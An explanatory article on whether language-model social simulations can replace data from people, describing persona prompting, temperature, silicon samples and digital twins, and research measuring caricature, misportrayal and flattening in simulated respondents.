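# Can social simulations with language models replace data from people?

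## How a language model plays a person, and what its answers are used for

A large language model is a program that continues text, for example by adding a plausible next line to a letter. If it is given a description of a pensioner in Leeds and a question about taxes, it produces an answer that such a pensioner might give. In social simulation, researchers and companies have language models produce the answers, posts or conversations of imagined people, and study the output instead of studying real people. The description of the person or group the model has to speak as is called a persona, and putting it into the model's instructions is called persona prompting.

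In 2026, academics and several industries use language models to simulate people. Political campaigns can test messages on focus groups of synthetic voters, the subject of Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026). Market research firms sell synthetic respondents. The Times of London models an artificial audience on its real one and prefers the term "synthetic research", according to Digiday's *How The Times is using AI to model synthetic focus groups*. AI laboratories test one model by having another play the customer or the patient.

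The main appeal of simulated respondents is saving time and money. Suchecki and Florès (2026) note in *Answering the persona, not the person* that vendors promise survey answers within minutes and for a fraction of the cost of fieldwork, including answers for people whom pollsters struggle to reach. An invented respondent also has no privacy to lose, but a simulation of a real individual uses that individual's own data. Simulation can also replace participants in studies that would expose them to distressing material. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), among the sharper critics of the practice, accept in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that simulation may be worth its harms in such studies.

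### From a prompt to an answer

A language model writes an answer by computing the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". A persona is also preceding text, so it affects the probabilities in the same way.

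Here is a short persona prompt, invented for illustration:

> You are a 67-year-old retired nurse in Ohio who votes Republican. How worried are you about the cost of housing: very, somewhat or hardly? Reply with one word.

The model receives only these words. The nurse's age, job, state and vote shift the probabilities of the possible replies, even if the model has no record of any such nurse. Suppose the probabilities are 0.70 for "somewhat", 0.25 for "very" and 0.05 for "hardly". The software draws one reply, most likely "Somewhat", and returns only that word. To learn that a quarter of the draws would be "very", the researcher has to send the prompt many times and count the replies.

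A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the likeliest reply. If pᵢ is the model's probability for reply i and T is the temperature, the software draws reply i with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.5 the nurse's three replies move to about 88, 11 and less than 1 per cent, and with T close to zero she says "somewhat" every time. At T = 2 they move to 54, 32 and 14 per cent. But a high temperature makes the wording more random as well as the opinion. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, produced nonsense at a temperature of 1.4 while its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

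The probabilities depend on how developers trained the model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, news articles, code and web forums. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it will continue almost any document in the voice of whoever seems to be writing. In post-training, developers take dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the model until the assistant's replies fit what people prefer. This produces an assistant model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as learning to simulate many characters and post-training as refining one of them, the Assistant.

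Base models and assistant models need different prompts. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave base models the start of an interview transcript in which the participant had just said they were a Democrat, and had the models continue it. They told assistant models to answer as a Democrat would. The base models' combined answers came closer to the spread of answers among real Americans than the assistant models' did. One possible reason is that an assistant model is already playing a helpful character, which then has to play the voter, and the answers lose variety in that extra step. Grief-Albert and colleagues do not rule out the simpler explanation that post-training merely makes output less random.

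An assistant model's answers can lose all their variation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an assistant model that gave the same one of two answers in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, the same model correctly put it at 70 to 30. So answering as one person and estimating what many people would answer are separate tasks, and assistant models are generally better at the second. On the benchmark *SimBench* (2025), base models come closest to human answers on questions that divide people, while assistant models come closest on questions where people mostly agree. Developers do not release the base versions of their strongest models, so anyone who wants to use the strongest model has to use an assistant.

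### Four set-ups

What researchers build out of such prompts depends on whether they care about a population, an individual, an interaction or a machine.

For a population they use a silicon sample, a set of simulated respondents whose personas match the make-up of a real population. Argyle and colleagues introduced the method with GPT-3, a model from 2020. They turned each participant in several large American surveys into a first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had the model complete it. The backstories deal with an obvious objection, that the people who write on the internet are a lopsided selection of the public. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the estimate is

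P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories.

Only the first factor, how each kind of person votes, comes from the model, while the second, how common each kind is, comes from a proper survey. The method therefore corrects the mix of people in the sample, but not the model's errors about how a given kind of person votes.

A digital twin is a simulation of one real individual, built from that person's own answers or interview. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults to talk for about two hours with an automated voice interviewer. They put each transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, into a prompt and asked the model survey questions that the same person had answered separately. A twin can be checked against the person it simulates, whereas a silicon sample made from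 group traits is usually checked against group totals. Because people don't always answer the same question the same way, the participants took the survey again two weeks later, and the agreement between their two sets of answers served as the benchmark.

In a group of interacting agents, one simulated person's output becomes another's input. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated a small virtual town with 25 characters. Each began with a one-paragraph description and then accumulated a written log of events. The software retrieved the log entries relevant to the current situation, occasionally had the model draw broader conclusions from them, and had it write a plan for the day. The researchers gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party; she invited twelve others, and five came. The set-up is appealing because nobody scripted the guest list, but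 the lack of a script also means that one character's mistake can spread to the rest.

A user simulator is a language model that plays the human user in a conversation with an AI system under test or in training. It gets a persona and a task, such as returning a pair of shoes, and may also get facts to disclose only when asked. The customer-service test τ-bench works in roughly this way. The developer uses the simulated user as a tool for learning about the AI system.

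### How a simulated person can be wrong

Suppose a phone company asks simulated people whether they would buy its new model.

A simulated farmer, asked about a phone, replies, "We farmers don't care for gadgets, but this battery lasts two days, so yes." This answer contains a stereotype, a generalisation about the traits of a social group. But it still addresses the phone, a real farmer could have given it, and the other simulated farmers may all say something else.

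Caricature is simulated text that sets a persona apart from others by exaggerating its typical traits and neglecting the topic. A persona whose description mentions beekeeping might reply: "My bees never needed a phone, and the hive tells me all the news I want." This is a caricature even though it makes no claim about a social group, a real beekeeper might have written it as a joke, and the next beekeeper in the sample might exaggerate about honey instead. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) sets out this definition and a score based on it. The definition requires exaggeration because being recognisable is not a fault in itself. Beekeepers and grain farmers may well disagree about a pesticide ban, and a simulation should show that.

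Misportrayal occurs when a simulated member of a group sounds more like outsiders imitating the group than like members describing themselves. For example, a blind persona might say, "I'd get the cheaper one, since I still have to buy a separate device to read the screen aloud." Smartphones have screen readers built in, which blind users know and many sighted people do not. The answer is sober and on topic, and it ascribes no trait to blind people. A hundred personas could make the same mistake and differ in everything else.

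Flattening is the loss of differences between members of the same group. Plenty of nurses would say, "I'd compare prices and probably take the mid-range one." If a hundred simulated nurses all say this and real nurses are divided, the simulated sample is flat. Flattening can only be seen by comparing several answers, whereas a single sentence can contain a stereotype.

The faults often occur together, since exaggerated group traits tend to be stereotypes, but fixing one may not fix the others. For example, sampling more randomly can make the answers more varied without making any of them sound more like what a member of the group would say.

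### What the answers are for

How much these faults matter depends on how the answers are used. Simulated data are valid for a stated use if they lead to the same conclusion or decision as human data would. Four uses are common, and their standards differ.

The first use is estimating what a group thinks. The simulation succeeds if its answers are distributed as a human sample's would be, both overall and within each group of interest. If the answers vary less than people's do, it fails even when the average is right.

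Predicting the effect of an experiment instead means estimating the difference between people who received a treatment and people who did not. Suppose 40 per cent of the public support a policy, and 46 per cent do after reading an argument for it. A simulation that returns 55 and 61 per cent overstates support by 15 points but gets the argument's 6-point effect right. If it returns 40 and 52 per cent, it starts from the correct level of support but doubles the effect.

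A developer who tests an AI system on simulated users needs them to make the system fail where real users would, by being vague, forgetting the order number or losing patience. Their opinions hardly need to be representative. The test succeeds if it finds the same failures and ranks competing systems in the same order as a test with real users would. If the developer wants to quote a failure rate, that rate has to match too.

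Training an AI system with simulated users succeeds if the system then serves real people better. A higher score with the simulated users cannot show this, because the system may have learned the simulator's habits. But the system might still learn something useful from an unrealistic simulated user.

The same answers can be good enough for one use and not for another. Suchecki and Florès built a synthetic counterpart for each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey. For one of the two models they used, the counterparts' answers matched the typical answer for a given profile fairly well (a correlation of 0.59) but matched the actual person's answers poorly (0.28). They conclude that such data can be used to compare broad segments and try out questionnaires, but not to stand in for individuals. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*,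 likewise want researchers to check the features of the output that their question depends on. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, most compared the output with some human data, but fewer than half looked at how varied the output was.

The harm a mistake could do also matters. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, advise political parties to weigh the purpose of a simulated focus group, the risk of the decision and how firmly the simulation rests on real data. A party can tolerate a bad simulation in an internal brainstorm, but not when deciding whether to enter an alliance. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, make a similar distinction within science. A researcher who uses simulated answers to choose the next experiment will find out from that experiment whether they were any good.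 But reporting them as a finding about people requires a guarantee against systematic error, which a good match in a related study does not provide. Ipsos, which sells such simulations, ran a project with AI personas called *Marginal Moments* during a British general election and expected the personas to add most value in early creative work.

### Why believable answers prove little

Researchers can ask readers whether simulated answers sound right without any data from the group being simulated. Hullman and colleagues list several studies that use such tests to support their simulations. In one of them, by Argyle and colleagues, judges attributed 61.7 per cent of word lists by people to a human writer, and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's lists. This is good evidence that GPT-3's lists pass for human work, but it doesn't show that the voters being simulated would have written them. Argyle and colleagues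 treat these as separate questions, and also require that attitudes, background and behaviour be related in the output as they are in human data.

The virtual town's characters were meant to be believable, which is enough for a computer game. Park and colleagues had 100 people rank answers given in the characters' names by how believable they were. The full simulation's answers ranked higher than those of human writers who had watched a character's life and then played the part. Because the characters were fictional, there were no true answers to compare these with.

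In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the name of the politician or journalist who had faced each one. They showed the results to a cross-section of 948 Britons, who rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The participants also judged about half of the real answers to differ in content from the imitations, and their authenticity ratings were almost unrelated to how similar the two were. Real answers shown under the wrong speaker's name scored lower, so the participants were not simply accepting everything. They seem to have compared each answer with their idea of the speaker, and the imitation often fitted that idea better than the real answer did.

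People's ideas about a group can mislead them in the same way. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people more readily believed stereotypes about groups they had little personal experience with. A simulated answer may therefore seem more convincing because it is stereotyped, especially to readers who do not know the group. Pollsters most want to simulate people who are hard to reach, and these are often people the average reader has seldom met.

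## How caricature in simulated text is measured

Readers may well approve a caricature if they judge a simulated answer by their own idea of a group. Cheng and colleagues devised a score that does not depend on readers' judgments. Their framework, CoMPosT, is named after four features of a simulation: context, model, persona and topic. They compute the score by removing the persona or the topic from the prompt, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the resulting texts.

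### From three prompts to one score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-4 caricatures nonbinary people when they comment on health in an online forum. The calculation needs three sets of texts from the model, with prompts like these:

- **Simulation:** "A nonbinary person posted the following comment on health to an online forum."
- **Default persona:** the same sentence about "a person", with no group named.
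- **Default topic:** the sentence about a nonbinary person, with no mention of health.

The default-persona texts show how the model writes about health when the prompt specifies no particular persona. The default-topic texts show what it writes as a nonbinary person when the prompt specifies no topic. In a caricature, the persona shapes the text more than the topic does, so the simulation resembles the default-topic texts.

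Software compares texts by first converting each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Cheng and colleagues then test for individuation, which is whether the persona makes a recognisable difference to the text. They train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on 80 per cent of the simulation and default-persona texts and have it sort the remaining 20 per cent. Its accuracy is the individuation score. At 50 per cent the classifier does no better than chance, so the text can't be a caricature and the calculation stops. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show caricature, which also requires exaggeration.

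The next step is to find the words that separate the persona from the topic. Cheng and colleagues compare the default-topic texts with the default-persona texts and keep the words that are more frequent in one set than chance would explain. In the example, the persona's words might include "identity" and "inclusive", and the topic's words "sleep" and "diet". Each word gets an embedding too, averaged over the sentences in which it occurs. If p₁ to pₖ are the embeddings of the persona's words and t₁ to tₘ those of the topic's words, then

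V = (p₁ + … + pₖ)/k − (t₁ + … + tₘ)/m

is an axis that runs from the topic towards the persona. As a check, Cheng and colleagues left out one word at a time and confirmed that it lay closer to its own end of the axis than to the other. This held for every axis they built.

The position of a text along the axis is the cosine similarity between its embedding and V, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The average similarity of a set of texts means little by itself, because some personas and topics are closer in meaning than others. Cheng and colleagues therefore use the two defaults as end points. If the average similarity is a for the default persona, b for the default topic and s for the simulation, the exaggeration score is

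(s − a) / (b − a)

With invented values of a = −0.20, b = 0.30 and s = 0.15, this gives

(0.15 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

A score of 0.7 means that the simulated comments lie 70 per cent of the way from an unspecified person's comments on health to what the model writes as a nonbinary person when given no topic. A score of 0 would mean that the persona added none of its typical language, and a score of 1 would mean that the comments contained as much of that language as when no topic is given. The formula has no upper limit, and a simulation with s = 0.35 would score 1.1.

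### Which personas and topics scored highest in 2023

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4 with 15 personas: five racial or ethnic groups, three genders, three political leanings, three ages and an unspecified person. In the forum setting, the personas commented on 30 pairs of topics, each made up of a general and a specific version, such as "abortion" and "should abortion be legal?". Half the pairs came from the instruction site WikiHow and half from ProCon.org, which covers controversial questions. In an interview setting, the personas answered 30 contentious questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answer options removed. GPT-4 generated 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic.

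The classifier could tell every group from the unspecified person more often than chance. In the interviews, its average accuracy was above 95 per cent for every persona, so this measure of individuation isn't useful for ranking them. The exaggeration scores differed more. In the forum, they were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In the interviews, the 80-year-old replaced the Black persona in the top five. Men and women scored lowest.

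In simulated texts about how to read guitar music, one nonbinary persona described learning it as an empowering journey beyond the limits of gender and praised guitarists for being so accepting, while a male persona wrote that the step-by-step guide was easy to follow and had good pictures.

General topics produced more caricature than specific ones. The five topics with the highest caricature scores were health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. When Cheng and colleagues tried five levels of detail, from "health" to a question about the best thing a person had done for their mental health in a dark period, the score fell as the topics became more specific. Apart from this effect, the length of a topic made no difference.

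Controversial topics scored lower for caricature than uncontroversial ones, and the gap was widest for the conservative and liberal personas. The differences between topics remained when Cheng and colleagues put the forum topics into interviews and the interview questions into the forum, so the forum format does not seem to explain them. They advise asking specific questions.

### Scores for newer models

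GPT-4 is now an old model, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 15-persona test on 2026 models. Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Shachi*, a software framework for simulations, but with GPT-3.5-turbo, which is even older. Their scores differed from the original scores by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.23 when they shuffled the responses at random. This is good evidence that other researchers can reproduce the calculation.

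The closest thing to a newer result comes from *Who Holds the Pen?* (Lamia, Hossain and Khan, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. The model described 197 events from 2000 to 2025, each from the viewpoint of someone directly affected and someone indirectly affected. For the US Supreme Court's decision to end federal protection of abortion rights, these were a woman seeking an abortion and a pro-life advocate. The classifier distinguished the two kinds of persona from the default with 92 and 95 per cent accuracy. The average exaggeration score was 0.458 for the directly affected and 0.384 for the indirectly affected, a moderate difference relative to the spread of scores. Individual scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.77. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed similar or weaker patterns.

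So the models of 2024 and early 2025 still put a lot of the persona into their answers. But these figures cannot show whether caricature has grown or shrunk since 2023, because the personas are roles in an event, not demographic groups. A high score is also less of a fault here, because the calculation counts it as exaggeration when a woman seeking an abortion talks about her own situation, even though she has every reason to do so when the subject is abortion law.

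### What the score leaves out

A simulation can be full of stereotypes and still get a low exaggeration score. When GPT-4 wrote forum comments as a woman without a set topic, one of them was an enthusiastic review of a new vacuum cleaner. The comments for other personas did not focus on housework in this way, yet women had some of the lowest exaggeration scores. The score measures only how far an answer on a given topic moves towards the texts written without a set topic. A simulated woman's comment on guitar music therefore scores low if it keeps to that topic, even if the model's idea of a woman is stereotyped.

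The choice of default also affects the scores. Cheng and colleagues note that English speakers often take "person" to mean a man, and that the same pattern appears in language models' output. Male personas may therefore score low on caricature partly because the default persona is already implicitly male. Any other group that a model treats as the norm will likewise seem free of caricature.

The score is also an average, so a hundred varied comments and a hundred copies of one comment can get the same score. Less exaggerated text can even be less varied. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) compares personas whose opinions are common in their group with personas whose opinions are rare in it, such as a conservative who wants stricter gun laws. The statements from the unusual personas were less exaggerated but slightly more alike, scoring 0.416 on a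 measure of diversity, compared with 0.431 for the common personas.

The most serious limitation is that all three sets of texts come from the same model. Suppose real nonbinary people mention gender in a tenth of their forum comments and other people almost never do. A faithful simulation would then score above zero, but nobody can tell the right score from the model's texts alone. Cheng and colleagues regard the absence of caricature as necessary but not sufficient for a good simulation. Even this necessary condition is hard to check without human texts that show how much the groups normally differ.

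### Counting marked words

An earlier method compares descriptions of different groups. Linguists call an expression marked if it departs from an unstated default, as "male nurse" does. In *Marked Personas* (2023), Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky treated white people and men as the unmarked groups and looked for words that language models used significantly more often when describing other groups.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, applied this method to five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They had each model write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had the most marked words and the least varied texts, much as in the 2023 test of GPT-4. Typical marked words included "resilience" and "strength" for Black personas, "heritage" for several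 non-white groups and "faith" for Middle Eastern personas. Although the prompts were in English, up to 10.5 per cent of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for any other racial group.

Larger models were no better. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion did worst, while an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion did best. All five models produced fewer marked words when the prompt gave a surname such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman", or presented the persona's details as answers in an interview. The count of marked words therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so researchers who compare two models have to use the same prompts for both.

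Lutz and colleagues treat any marked difference between self-descriptions as undesirable because, they argue, there is little evidence that real people's self-descriptions can be told apart by race and gender alone. That is plausible, but they did not collect any self-descriptions from people.

### Generated personas beside real self-descriptions

For *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Americans six open questions, including what an average day was like and what skills they had. After removing suspicious responses, they had 756 texts by 126 people, with between 21 and 28 people in each of the five main racial and ethnic groups. They then gave the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, with personas based on the participants. They wrote the prompts at four levels of detail, from race alone to a profile with age, gender, occupation,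 nationality and relationship status. Across the three models and four levels, this produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 texts.

To find the marked words, they used the kind of test that also selects the words for the axis in CoMPosT. Let c₁ be the number of times a word occurs in a group's texts and c₂ the number of times it occurs in the texts of the reference group, here white people. N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of words in the two sets. In a larger background collection of P words, the word occurs p times. The test statistic is

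δ = [ln((c₁ + p) / (N₁ − c₁ + P − p)) − ln((c₂ + p) / (N₂ − c₂ + P − p))] / √(1/(c₁ + p) + 1/(c₂ + p))

A word counts as distinctive if δ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose "heritage" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words about Asian personas and 5 times in 10,000 words about white personas, and the background is the two sets combined. Then δ is about 2.4, so the word is distinctive. If it occurred only 6 times in the first set and once in the second, δ would be about 1.1. The ratio is the same, but the counts are too small to rule out chance.

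The models' marked words had little in common with those of real people. For the Hispanic personas, the models' words included "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "arroz" (rice), while the Hispanic participants' words included "technical", "science", "god" and "design". For the Asian personas, the models favoured "immigrant", "expectations" and "kimchi", while the Asian participants wrote about "math", "anime" and "games". The real groups did differ from white participants in their vocabulary, and some of the differences matched stereotypes, but people rarely distinguished themselves by their ancestry. The most characteristic words of human texts in every group were ordinary ones such as "people", "work" and "like".

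One objection is that the comparison was uneven, because the prompts told the models their race, whereas nobody reminded the participants of theirs just before they wrote. A model given only the word "Asian" and a question has little else to write about. But the survey's introduction described it as a study of how people express their identities, which would have been a natural cue to mention race. The models also kept using the racial vocabulary when they had the full profile. In any case, anyone who uses simulated respondents faces the same imbalance, because a prompt can't include everything about a real person.

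The generated texts were also less varied. On the diversity measure of Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, which is based on the average distance between embeddings, the human texts scored 1.910. The models' texts scored 1.621 with race alone and 1.713 with the full profile, so the extra details closed about a third of the gap. With race alone, the white personas scored 1.684 and the other groups between 1.101 and 1.388, whereas every group of human participants scored between 1.857 and 1.974. The models portrayed Asian and Native American people in particular as far more alike than they are.

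A search for insults would not detect this caricature. On an automatic rating of tone from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the models' text for Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, while text from Hispanic participants averaged 0.48. The models wrote about vibrant communities and resilience, which a reader might mistake for respect.

### When a group has no typical answer

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) chose a task on which groups should barely differ, whereas people's accounts of themselves might reasonably vary with their background. They showed 300 people inkblots and abstract paintings and asked for three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each picture brought to mind. For each pair of opposing groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, they asked another 300 people to predict both groups'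 associations. They gave both tasks to GPT-4o mini and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. For the first task, the prompt contained a persona as simple as "You are a Republican".

A language model then received each set of seven associations and had to guess which of the two groups it belonged to. If the groups give indistinguishable answers, the guesses are right about half the time. These are the percentages of correct guesses when GPT-4o mini did the guessing:

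| Source of the associations | Republican or Democrat | Man or woman | Extrovert or introvert | City or country person | Morning or night person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answering for themselves | 49.3 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| People predicting a group | 65.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o mini answering as a persona | 50.5 | 50.9 | 77.3 | 55.6 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o mini predicting a group | 90.4 | 84.9 | 99.9 | 95.4 | 97.0 |
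| Llama 3.2 answering as a persona | 64.0 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 predicting a group | 79.3 | 90.4 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 85.7 |

Whether someone was a Republican or a Democrat did not help predict what they saw in an inkblot. People still expected a difference, and the models predicted a much larger one. Zhao and colleagues call the models' error "stereotype hallucination" because the predicted differences neither matched differences between real people nor exaggerated tendencies in the answers the models gave as personas.

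Two features of the design may have inflated the numbers. Before predicting, both people and models read a false statement that research had found significant differences between the groups. A model that follows instructions literally would then produce such differences. A language model may also recognise another model's stereotypes more easily than a person's. When Llama did the guessing, its accuracy ranged from 71.0 to 99.6 per cent on GPT-4o mini's predictions, compared with 57.4 to 79.0 per cent on people's. The gap is smaller for some groups but remains for all five pairs.

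This result qualifies the finding that assistant models estimate a population's answers better than they answer as one person. GPT-4o mini came close to the human figures for politics and gender when it answered as a persona, but was far off when it estimated them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models predict groups well where opinions already follow familiar patterns, as on many survey questions, and badly elsewhere. If so, accuracy on old polls is weak evidence of accuracy on a new issue. The two models in the study are small, though, and larger ones might predict better.

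When the models answered as a persona, their associations were less varied than people's for every pair of groups, even at a temperature of 1. To see whether better information would help, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a participant's real associations for three pictures and asked it to predict the same person's associations for a fourth. Its answers became more varied, but were still less varied than people's.

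The researchers put the associations into the prompt, although the study's abstract calls this fine-tuning. The abstract also says that the stereotypes persisted, but the researchers tested only predictions for individuals. These predictions lost the differences between individuals but did not add any between groups. Two people from opposite groups were almost as similar as two people from the same group, just as in the human data.

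## Why simulated group members sound like outsiders and like one another

Except for the inkblot study, the studies described so far compare a model's text with its other texts or with what group members write. These comparisons can show that a portrayal is wrong, but not whether an outsider would give the same one. Testing that also requires answers from outsiders who try to speak as members, which Wang and colleagues collected.

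### Insiders, outsiders and four models

The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. Some answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as a member of a group they did not belong to, such as a white person speaking as a Black person. The 16 identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. The researchers also prompted four models from 2023 to speak from the perspective of each identity, for example a Black woman living in America. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a same-sized model trained without moralising replies. For every identity and question, they collected 100 answers from each source.

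One of the nine questions asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two asked for political opinions on topics where a large election survey had found that the groups differed most. Three were annotation tasks, in which participants explained whether a message was toxic or rewrote a text to make it more positive. The last three were imaginary product tests and social situations, used only to see how varied the models' answers could get.

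Wang and colleagues used six measures to decide whether a model sounded more like insiders or outsiders. Two compared wording, two compared embeddings, and two compared where the answers fell on a five-point scale, such as how hard they made life in America seem. The researchers first deleted phrases that named the identity, so that a model could not match the outsiders just by repeating "as a woman". With six measures and four models, there were 24 comparisons for the question about identity and 48 for the two political questions.

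On the identity question, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, they were significantly closer to outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for white people. So non-binary people and people with impaired vision were the only groups for whom the models were closer to outsiders in most comparisons on both kinds of question. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border, though few sighted voters have seen them in person either.

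The annotation tasks showed no such effect. Identity made little difference to how people judged a message, so insiders and outsiders gave similar answers, and a model's answers could hardly be closer to one group's than to the other's. Elsewhere too, a separate check often found no significant difference between insiders and outsiders, though the differences were clearer for Black people and Black women. The counts therefore show which group a model resembled more, but not that the difference was large. The result of 23 out of 24 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the six measurements were made on the same texts and so are not independent.

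The evidence for flattening is more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than insiders did on nearly every measure and for nearly every group. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three points on the five-point scale. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. The human participants' answers were more varied. One used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about who other people think "qualifies" as non-binary.

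### Text about a group and text by its members

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the training data. Online text seldom records who wrote it. If a blind man reviews a kettle and doesn't mention his eyesight, a model can learn nothing about blind people from the review. The words "blind people" appear in texts such as charity appeals, news reports and novels, many of them by sighted authors. A persona prompt contains the group's name, so the model is more likely to produce the kind of text that usually surrounds that name.

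If this is right, the groups most affected should be those that outsiders mention more often than members do. The researchers suggest that all three groups from the identity question fit this description. White Americans rarely mention being white because they take it as the norm, while other people do mention it. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers did not count who writes about whom in any training data.

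A test with names gives this explanation some support. People's names often appear alongside text they wrote, for instance in a byline. When the prompt used a name such as "Darnell Pierre" or "Ebony Washington" instead of stating a race and gender, the answers for Black men and Black women mostly became more like those of insiders, although Llama 2 was an exception for Black men. Names typical of white people helped less. Lutz and colleagues' finding that surnames reduce marked words is consistent with this. But a name cannot indicate that someone is blind or non-binary, so using names cannot help with the two groups that the models misportrayed most consistently.

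An alternative explanation is that outsiders and models were both asked to play someone else, while insiders spoke as themselves. Anyone told to speak as a blind person about immigration is likely to mention blindness, if only to show that they are following the instruction. The test with names fits this explanation equally well, because a name is a weaker cue to perform an identity. The explanation works less well for the question about what it is like to be a member of the group, which gave insiders just as much reason to write about their identity. On that question, the models' answers were still closer to the outsiders' than to the insiders' for three groups.

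The outsiders in a model's training text may also differ from outsiders today. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 intersectional groups, meaning groups defined by several identities at once, on traits that feature in stereotypes. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and white, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively.

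The researchers measured the gap as a Wasserstein distance, which is how far the ratings would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between people's own ratings of different traits was about 0.32, and the average distance between models and people was 1.5 to 2 times that. No model matched people equally well for all subgroups. On disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status, every model fell short of the researchers' threshold for parity, a ratio of four-fifths.

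These harsh ratings are compatible with the flattering tone of the Hispanic personas that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues generated, because rating a group and speaking as a member of it are different tasks. A researcher who checks only the tone of the personas could miss the low opinion of the group that appears in the ratings.

### What the training loss rewards

Wang and colleagues also attribute flattening to cross-entropy, a loss function that measures the penalty developers train language models to minimize. Their claim that it rewards the more likely output and so discourages a wide range of answers is not correct as stated.

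Suppose that 60 per cent of nurses support a cap on rents and 40 per cent oppose it, and that the training text reflects this split. The model gives a probability of q to "support" and 1 − q to "oppose". For each example, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. On average, that is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.673, when the model's probability of "support", q, is 0.6, which matches the share of nurses who support. It rises to 0.778 at q = 0.8 and to 1.848 at q = 0.99, because a model that is nearly certain of "support" is penalised heavily whenever the answer is "oppose". A model that minimised cross-entropy would therefore reproduce the disagreement among nurses, and so would answers drawn from it at a temperature of 1.

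Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove a general version of this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure uniformity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. This chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for the nurses and 0.68 for a split of 80 to 20. They show that a model's uniformity differs from its target's by at most the square root of the model's excess cross-entropy, which is the amount by which its penalty exceeds the lowest possible one. A model that predicts 80 to 20 for the nurses has an excess of 0.105, so the difference can be at most 0.32, and it is actually 0.16. As the excess shrinks to zero, the difference must too.

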